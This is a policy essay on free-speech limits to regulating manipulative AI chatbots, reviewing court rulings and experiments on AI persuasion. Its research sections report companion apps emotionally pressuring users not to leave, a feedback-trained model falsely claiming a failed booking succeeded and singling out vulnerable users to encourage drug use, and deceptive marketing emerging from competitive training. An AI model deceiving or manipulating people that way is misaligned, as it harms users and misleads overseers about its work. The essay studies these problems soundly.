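Children also have free speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. Barthold thinks bans on companion chatbots for minors would fail in the same way, because they single out messages delivered through friendly conversation and would block a teenager's harmless role-play or religious discussion along with the dangerous exchanges. He also thinks a legal duty of care would not avoid the problem, because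 a duty to make a product safe is a duty to censor it when the product consists of words. On that view, the general duties described earlier would face the same objection.

He thinks a law that makes chatbots refer suicidal users to a crisis line might survive strict scrutiny, because its purpose is compelling and users get the referral when they need it. He would oppose a law that also made the chatbot end the conversation, since the referral alone restricts less speech and the user may be worse off if the chatbot stops responding.

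The most important exception for commercial AI is commercial speech, which mainly means speech that proposes a transaction. The Supreme Court first gave it firm protection in 1976, when it struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, reasoning that customers need such information. Under a test from 1980, the government may ban commercial speech that is false or misleading. It may restrict truthful advertising if the rule directly advances a substantial government interest and is not much broader than necessary. Because the protection depends on advertising's value as information, a sales technique that informs nobody has a weaker claim to it.

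A company's wish for profit does not make all its speech commercial. Readers pay for newspapers, as Barthold points out, but an opinion column is still not an advertisement. The bookshop assistant's praise of a book it sells is clearly commercial, but a companion chatbot's plea for the user to stay usually isn't, even if the company makes more money when the user stays. The pitch for the $30 book therefore gets only the lesser First Amendment protection given to advertising, while the companion's eight months of nightly conversation may get full protection.

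Figueroa would prohibit companies from slipping undisclosed advertising into conversations with AI companions, because users reasonably think they are talking to a companion and not a salesman. He admits that the harm from each purchase may look trivial, but he fears damage to the conversation itself once users can no longer tell which remarks somebody paid for.

### Rulings since 2025

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) made age checks easier to defend. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages, and applied only intermediate scrutiny. Barthold reads the decision narrowly because it concerned material that is obscene for minors, which they have no right to see, unlike a chatbot's conversation about homework or loneliness. Judges may read it more broadly. Mike Masnick, a critic of these laws, blames the decision's influence for the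 spread of age checks beyond pornography (Masnick and Gellis, *Netchoice stories*). In June 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its social media restrictions for minors.

*Chiles v. Salazar* supports the case against regulation. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to practise conversion therapy, which aims to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for a counsellor, holding that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulated her speech based on its viewpoint. A state therefore can't escape the First Amendment by calling a conversation a treatment. But the counsellor was a human being with something to say, so the ruling doesn't rebut Salib's or Atkinson's arguments.

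As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a companion-chatbot law is constitutional. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that applied the New York law to a specific product, which is unsurprising two months before the law takes effect. The closest evidence comes from social media cases, in which judges disagree.

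Courts have blocked all or part of several states' social media laws on First Amendment grounds. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* describes a law against algorithms and design features that could cause users to become addicted, develop an eating disorder or kill themselves. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked it because its provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech". On 27 February 2026, another federal court blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors, and DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) notes that the court's analysis built on *Moody*. In Nebraska, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026), a judge blocked age checks and parental consent rules but let the state require a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account.

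California did better with its law on addictive feeds. In August 2026, a judge refused to block it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). He reasoned that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of a minor's own interests rather than the company's speech. A state could try the same argument on sycophancy, since a chatbot that agrees with everything a child believes also reflects the child. The comparison is imperfect, because a feed arranges existing posts while a chatbot writes new sentences.

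In 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, failed to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge's finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) objects that the decision rested on xAI's waiting almost three months to sue. Either way, the ruling offers little guidance on regulating AI flattery.

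### How three rules would fare

A law that forbids the bookshop's assistant from inventing a shortage would be constitutional under every theory. The claim is commercial and false, so even Barthold's view would not protect it. In 2012, the Supreme Court protected a man who lied about winning a medal, but the justices distinguished his boast from lies told to obtain money. For Atkinson and colleagues, the output probably isn't speech, and even if the shop's instruction made it speech, it would still be a commercial lie. Salib would give some weight to the customer's interest in hearing the assistant, but the customer gains nothing from a false stock count. Norton's theory also supports the ban, though ordinary deception law is enough to justify it.

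The EU's proposed blacklist covers creating an impression of scarcity. If an American state copied that phrase without limiting it to false impressions, its law might also forbid an AI assistant from truthfully telling a customer that only two copies of a book are left. A customer who needs the book by Friday would want to know that. The state would have to defend this restriction on truthful commercial speech under the First Amendment test for advertising.

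The theories diverge most over a ban on flattering minors. Barthold finds the wording vague in a Michigan bill that would stop chatbots from prioritizing validation of a minor's beliefs. He also doubts that a state could satisfy strict scrutiny by arguing that a chatbot agrees too much with a child. On his view, New York's outright ban on flattery would be even harder to defend, and the Arkansas ruling supports him. A court could also point to parental controls as a less restrictive alternative.

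Age checks add to the state's difficulties. Barthold would allow them only at the point where a user asks for something that minors have no right to see. That works for sexual material, which users usually request, but not for flattery, because the chatbot supplies it unprompted and there is no request to trigger the check.

Salib's approach would give New York a much better chance, but the state would probably still have to show that flattery does real harm and that the ban reduces it. None of the supporters' evidence isolates the effect of flattery. Under the theory of Atkinson and colleagues, free speech law would probably not block the ban, at least where the flattery came from training and not from an instruction. Norton's reasoning would favour a narrower law against flattery that a company uses to keep a child talking without the child realising it. The lesser protection for advertising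 would help the state only when the flattery was part of a sales pitch.

**A required label on sponsored answers.** The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. But since a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court has let governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech if they help prevent deception and aren't unduly burdensome. A "sponsored" label above a paid recommendation fits that description very well. Barthold accepts the principle, and the label would be even easier to defend under Salib's theory or that of Atkinson and colleagues. It would also serve Norton's aims, because customers would learn about the influence before acting on it.

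Labels draw objections when they carry the government's advice. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked a requirement to tell minors about the health effects of social media. On 13 November 2026, the trade association NetChoice sued New York over similar warnings. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, objects that the state is forcing websites to display the state's own script. Barthold makes the same complaint about California's rule that companion chatbots must urge minors to take a break, since whether someone should take a break is an opinion. He accepts that "I am not a human" is a fact, but thinks repeating it every hour is too burdensome. A sponsorship label avoids most of these problems because it states a fact about a payment and is needed only when someone has paid.

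### Other constitutions

This dispute is largely American. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets governments restrict it by law when necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect health or other people's rights. Judges ask whether the restriction is proportionate and generally allow governments more latitude with advertising than with political speech. A European court could therefore accept that a chatbot's flattery is expression and still uphold a ban on using flattery to hold a child's attention.

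In 1989, Canada's Supreme Court upheld Quebec's ban on commercial advertising aimed at children under 13. The judges agreed that the ban limited free expression, but thought the limit reasonable because advertisements easily manipulate young children. An American court would find it hard to approve such a broad ban on truthful advertising.

These foreign rules may still affect Americans. The Cato Institute worries about the "Brussels effect", in which American companies design their products to satisfy EU law and then sell the same versions at home. If a company makes its chatbot less affectionate to comply with a European rule, a user in Ohio may get that version too. She can't vote against the rule or challenge it under the First Amendment, though she can look for another chatbot.

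## How far commercial AI products change choices and beliefs

An American state would need evidence of harm to defend a ban on flattery, as would the FTC to allege unfairness and a European authority to apply Article 5 of the AI Act. Researchers now know quite a lot about how far AI products change what people choose and believe, but much less about whether those people end up worse off.

### The book-shopping experiment

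*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the bookshop example. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, and each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly designated as "sponsored" a fifth of the books that participants saw.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Another was instructed to persuade people to choose them. A third had the same instructions, but participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label. The last was instructed to persuade people and hide that it was doing so.

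| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Assistant, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Assistant, told to persuade, with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Assistant, told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

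Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Customers using the search page picked one only slightly more often, and moving the shop into a chat window made little difference. Instructing the assistant to persuade had a much larger effect, adding 34 percentage points to the neutral assistant's rate. Roughly one customer in three therefore chose a different book because of a few lines in a system prompt. The five models did not differ significantly.

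The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and label, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers chose sample sizes to detect differences of about ten points and ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so labels may still help a little. But more than half of the people who were given the warning chose a sponsored book anyway.

Only 22.3% of participants with the openly persuasive assistant reported any bias, though the books they named as promoted were usually sponsored. Hiding the persuasion reduced that share to 14.6% but also eliminated more than half of the seller's gain over neutral descriptions, so a company that wants to steer customers without their noticing has to give up some sales.

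The assistants seldom needed to lie. Salvi and colleagues found demonstrably false praise only about three percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Superlatives were almost universal for the sponsored books, but the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation. Still, it suggests that a rule against invented shortages would miss many of the tactics that work. The bookshop's assistant could remark that the short introduction to Rome is rather dry, say nothing more about it, and then speak warmly about the history that assumes the reader knows Latin.

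### Whether the buyers lost anything

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the version, and the differences could be due to chance. Someone who opposes regulation can reasonably read this as a sign that nobody was harmed, because the persuaded customers valued their books about as much as everyone else did and one publisher merely won a sale from another. A supporter can reply that successful manipulation produces contented customers, such as Sunstein's car buyer, who would also have kept the car.

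Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models generated "genuine conviction", arguing that people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money. That is plausible, but the test is a weak measure of how much participants valued the books. The average price in the catalogue was $7.40, yet about two-thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar. Participants also decided before reading any of the book, so a beginner who had picked the Roman history would not yet have found that it contained Latin.

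The design also made serious losses to customers unlikely. In each search, the assistant retrieved the five books that best matched the customer's request, and one of those five became the sponsored title at random, so it should have suited her about as well as the other four. A real shop promotes whichever book a publisher has paid for, which may suit her much worse. Or an advertiser might match books to readers carefully, which could make both the persuasion stronger and the purchase better.

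The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them choose again. Where the assistant had tried to persuade people, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. Only about a third had kept their book in the first place, so the drop amounts to roughly one in seven of them, though Salvi and colleagues call it modest. Since the books had not changed, these people either resented how they had come to choose them or decided that the advice was worth less than they had thought.

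This is some evidence that customers care about process harm, though the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have prompted some of the regret. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

The keep-or-cash test also leaves out the effect on other publishers. If the assistant calls a publisher's book dry, that publisher loses the sale even if the customer is happy with the book they chose instead.

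Manipulative wording can also be a poor predictor of how far people's beliefs change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice on matters such as investing or loneliness. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. The researchers then ran several existing automated tests for manipulative or unethical language on the transcripts, and none of the scores predicted how far people's beliefs moved. A general rating of persuasiveness did, but only weakly. A regulator who counts manipulative phrases is therefore not measuring how much a chatbot changes beliefs or whether it harms users.

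### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The evidence on companion chatbots is different because the people who kept chatting did not seem to want to. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two people classified the replies.

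On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.ai, 31% on Replika and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion chatbot can evidently let people leave without manipulating them. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the other companies had asked for this behaviour or whether it had emerged in training.

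The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then sent a goodbye as instructed. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or a manipulative reply taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

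| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims the user's leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
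| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Acts as if the user may not leave | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

Every tactic the researchers tested kept people chatting longer than a polite farewell. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent 3.6 more messages on average, against 0.23 after a polite goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase in engagement as up to 14-fold, a roughly accurate ratio that is so large mainly because hardly anyone replies to a polite goodbye. The gain in time was about 80 seconds.

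People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment did not explain any of the extra engagement. In a sample of conversations, three-quarters of the people who sent at least one more message repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One participant, whose companion had "grabbed" them by the arm to stop them leaving, suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

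That is better evidence of process harm than anything in the book experiment. The users had announced a decision, the chatbot worked against it, and they got no detectable pleasure from the delay. The outcome harm was a minute or so of lost time. A companion that delayed a user by 80 seconds every night would take about eight hours from her over a year, but the trick would probably stop working once she learned that the "one more thing" was never very interesting. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which the effects of nudges faded with repetition.

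Participants were much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit when the app pleaded with them to stay or refused to let them go. Promising one more thing had no significant effect on any of these responses, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company guided by its usage figures and complaints would therefore tend to settle on promising one more thing, the tactic that holds people longest.

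Guilt did not explain why people stayed, but few people feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the chatbot's hint that users would miss something by leaving worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. This experiment does not show what happens after eight months of nightly conversation, when someone might well feel that leaving is cruel.

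The experiments also included only adults. They support part of the reasoning behind Washington's ban on simulated distress, since the tactic exists and works on adults, but nobody has shown how much longer it would keep a 13-year-old talking. De Freitas and colleagues call for research on adolescents for this reason.

### Political persuasion and the power of many facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, but they compare methods of persuasion that a seller could also use. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

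Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.60 points. Personalisation based on details such as people's initial views, age and party added only 0.43 points on average. Some psychologically sophisticated strategies, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

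Other research on personalisation has found much the same. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding gains of about three points. In the book experiment, personalisation was associated with more sponsored choices, but the assistant was using tastes that customers had just described to it. These results weaken the idea that a company needs a secret psychological profile to change someone's mind. They also weaken one possible argument for New York's limit on chatbots' memory, though remembered details might still deepen a child's attachment, which none of these political experiments tested.

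Persuasion by facts can be less legitimate than it looks. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. Hardly anyone could check that many claims in nine minutes, so listeners had little practical ability to examine and reject them. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the co-author David Rand does not think lies are more compelling than truth. It is more likely that a model pushed to produce more facts eventually runs short of accurate ones.

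*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in experiments about real elections. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed their preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when explicitly told to remain truthful.

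AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. It also changed political opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write and how quickly, because when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Donating to Save the Children does not obviously harm the donor, but a company could use the same ability to sell people extended warranties they don't need.

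### What happens outside the laboratory

Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective in the real world. They suggest that laboratory results may be too high because people outside an experiment usually have more to lose from being wrong and hear competing opinions. In the book experiment, participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas a customer in a real shop could have read a review that mentioned the Latin.

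For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

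The covert instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of the votes and the covert instruction about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot usually had no opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity does not fully explain the weaker effect, since people who did receive the arguments changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. A brief aside in a chat about household budgets is probably a weak argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were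 a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it less during the study, when the researchers were paying them to use it.

The result is reassuring about secret political campaigns, at least when they are restrained and run through a system prompt. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that special training could make a model more persuasive and that their participants knew they might encounter persuasive information.

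The experiment on basic income is much less reassuring about shopping. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but everyone who opens the bookshop's assistant wants a book, so the assistant can make a sponsored recommendation every time. The companion can likewise plead with users to stay whenever they end a conversation. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much either tactic would achieve in ordinary use.

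*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) provides some field data on shopping, from people who agreed to share their browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the week after an assistant recommended a brand that the user had not recently searched for or visited, 7.2% of users searched for the brand by name, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier periods. Visits to the brand's own website rose by 2.4 percentage points, and visits to pages for the brand at online retailers rose by 1.0 point. The increases were less than half as large when an assistant mentioned a brand in passing.

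People who ask about running watches may already intend to buy one, so Iannelli and Ai compared each recommended brand with similar brands that the same answer had not named. Interest in the unnamed brands barely changed. They cannot rule out that some users already had the recommended brand in mind. They also work for a company that sells this kind of measurement, and they did not publish their sample size.

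One percentage point is far less than the 34 points that an instruction to persuade added in the book experiment, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the book buyers had to choose something and these users could do nothing. The recommendations here were also ordinary advice, not paid promotion, and the researchers could not see whether anyone bought anything. The data shows that real users act on what assistants recommend, which makes a paid recommendation worth selling, but not how much more they would buy if the assistant were trying to persuade them, or whether they would regret it.

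OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, but as of early December no independent field experiment appears to have measured how sponsored answers change what people buy. An advertising company could run its own experiment by randomly varying the AI's instructions and comparing purchases, returns and complaints. The attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI this year asked about advertising, and they may see such results before researchers do.

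## Whether a rule can tell manipulation from persuasion

In the shopping experiment, persuasive instructions led about a third of customers to choose a different book, but a good human bookseller changes customers' minds too. A law that punishes manipulation but allows persuasion has to say what an authority must prove. That might be the company's intent, the assistant's technique or the conversation's effect on the customer.

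The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* distinguish persuasion from manipulation in general terms. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, provided the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. In one of the Commission's examples, software that reads customers' emotions is persuasive if customers know about it and it improves the support they get, but manipulative if it secretly picks the moment when they are most likely to accept a higher price. The two systems might show customers very similar messages, so an authority would need to look beyond the conversation to tell them apart.

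### What the company intended

Intent is easiest to prove when the company has written it down. If the bookshop's system prompt orders the assistant to tell hesitant customers that only two copies remain, an investigator who obtains the prompt has most of the evidence needed, even if no customer believed the claim. A more careful shop would tell the assistant to recommend the Roman history where possible and not to deceive anyone, which shows only the intent to sell that every shop has.

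The harder problem arises when a model learns to manipulate because users reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error, and users tended to rate it lower if it admitted this. Without being told to, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

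In another setting, some simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An inspector who posed as an ordinary customer would have found nothing wrong. The researchers had written hints of gullibility into those users' descriptions, so a model might find it harder to identify vulnerable people in real life.

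El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that training models to compete for simulated customers increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Under a rule based on intent, a company could cite such instructions in its defence.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a real example. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It had meant to please its users, which is different from meaning to manipulate them.

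A law could treat a company as intending whatever it knows its product does and chooses not to fix. That would cover a company that saw the problem in its own tests and sold the model anyway, but it would also give companies a reason not to run the tests. The European Commission does not require intent under the AI Act, but it makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions. An authority would then mostly be deciding whether the company was careful enough, much as under Klenk's negligence standard.

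### Which technique the assistant used

A rule about techniques applies to what the assistant says, regardless of why it says it. It would cover a false claim that a product is running out, whether the claim came from the prompt or from training on sales data. It would probably miss a remark that a competing introductory book on Rome is rather dry, because a legislature can hardly ban negative opinions of books.

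Many techniques are also hard to define without words that call for judgement. For a study at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues defined eight manipulative tactics with help from outside experts. In their definitions, an appeal to fear stirs up "excessive" negative emotions, and maligning a group can include blaming it "unfairly". False urgency involves pressing someone to decide by "emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity", which could also describe a truthful warning that only two copies of a book are left. Even an expert reading the conversation would have to check the stock to know whether the warning was true.

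### What effect the conversation had

A rule about effects would apply whenever the assistant changed the customer's decision. It would cover selective praise and the remark about the dry book if they changed what she bought, but not clumsy pressure that failed. It would also cover good advice. Suppose a customer asks for the Roman history but buys the beginner's introduction because the assistant warned her about the Latin. The assistant has changed her decision in a way that helps her. The rule therefore needs a further test, such as whether she suffered a loss or whether the assistant used a forbidden technique.

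Effects on one person are also hard to prove, since nobody can rerun her conversation without the manipulation. European consumer law therefore asks how an average consumer would probably react. The Commission explains that this is not a statistical test, so an authority need not show that a certain percentage of customers was misled. Courts use their own judgement, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases may affect even an average consumer's decisions. But the average consumer's reaction is of little use for judging a message that an assistant has tailored to one person's weaknesses. In such cases, the guidelines let authorities consider the effect on that person instead.

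### Google DeepMind's experiments

The most direct evidence on how techniques relate to effects comes from the DeepMind study, published in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. They tested public policy, finance and health in each country.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. The question might be about a policy such as police use of facial recognition, how to split a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two fictional supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to read flip cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which also argued for one side. The researchers instructed the model either to pursue a covert goal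 without deceiving anyone ("non-explicit steering") or to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics ("explicit steering").

A view counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. It counted as switched if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up some of their bonus payment.

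| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: view switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
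| Finance: invested from bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: view switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial from bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed views most in finance, where explicit steering made the odds of a strengthened view almost five times as high. In policy and finance, both versions of the model beat the cards on both measures of belief and got more people to sign petitions and invest their bonus. The differences in donations, requests for advice and every health action could be due to chance.

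On health topics, the model with only a covert goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety guardrails may have made it less engaging on medical subjects, and participants did find it more repetitive there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

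### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues then used a language model to look for the eight tactics in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering. Under non-explicit steering, the model had instructions not to deceive anyone, but at least one tactic still appeared in 8.8% of replies.

Explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative tactics but made no significant difference to any of the policy outcomes. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so these correlations do not prove that guilt backfires. The comparison between the two versions of the model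 is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

Manipulative tactics may still help sometimes. Explicit steering strengthened more views in finance and switched more in health, and the researchers did not count tactics in those domains. They conclude that the frequency of tactics does not consistently predict success.

That is a problem for a rule about techniques, because a company could cut the share of replies with manipulative tactics from 30% to 9% and impress its regulator while still changing users' political views about as often. Supporters who care about process harm can accept this, because they object to gaslighting even when it fails. But a legislator who wants to reduce people's losses cannot assume that reducing manipulative tactics will do so.

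A rule about effects would be no better at telling manipulation from persuasion. The two versions of the model changed policy views by similar amounts, so an authority that saw only the results could not have told which version was more manipulative. It also could not assume that a test on British investors would predict the effects on Indian patients. The study had no group that talked to a model without an agenda, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from ordinary discussion of the arguments.

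The inconsistent link between tactics and results is also a problem for Article 5 of the AI Act, which requires an authority to connect the two.

### How well software detects manipulation

Popular chatbots have too many conversations for people to read, so a regulator or company that wants to check them all needs software. The detector that Akbulut and colleagues used was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that university experts had labelled. On a harder set, it agreed with human reviewers only 57.3% of the time, and the reviewers confirmed 69.9% of its flags. Because the researchers had filled this set with borderline cases and left out obviously innocent replies, the detector would probably do better on ordinary conversations, but companies and regulators are most likely to argue over borderline cases.

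People disagree about those cases too. When experts reviewed a small number of them, their agreement with the software was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with lay reviewers was −0.046, which is no better than chance.

Smith and colleagues had similar trouble when they built a chat interface to warn users about manipulation. Two of them labelled 100 replies separately and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.352 and 0.486 on a similar scale. A language model used as a detector scored at most 0.106 against their labels. The team abandoned the detector and instead had the manipulative model record each tactic as it used it. A company could hardly expect a model that had learned to flatter during training to do the same.

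Identifying the exact manipulative tactic is even harder. In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of prompting language models to identify tactics in film dialogue. For four tactics, including denial and evasion, each method found at most 14% of the instances, and at most 26% of its labels were correct.

Newer models may do better, but progress will be hard to measure on borderline cases, because people do not agree on the right answers.

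Software could instead try to predict the effect on the user. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcripts of their experiment, along with each person's initial belief, and asked how far that belief had moved. The predictions were somewhat informative, with a correlation of between 0.38 and 0.46 with the real changes, but even the best model was wrong by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. Such predictions might help a company decide which conversations to study, but they are too inaccurate to be a good basis for a fine.

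### A million conversations

Even a much better detector would produce many false flags if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's million conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 9,000 conversations and wrongly flag 49,500.

| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
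| Not manipulative | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | 941,500 |

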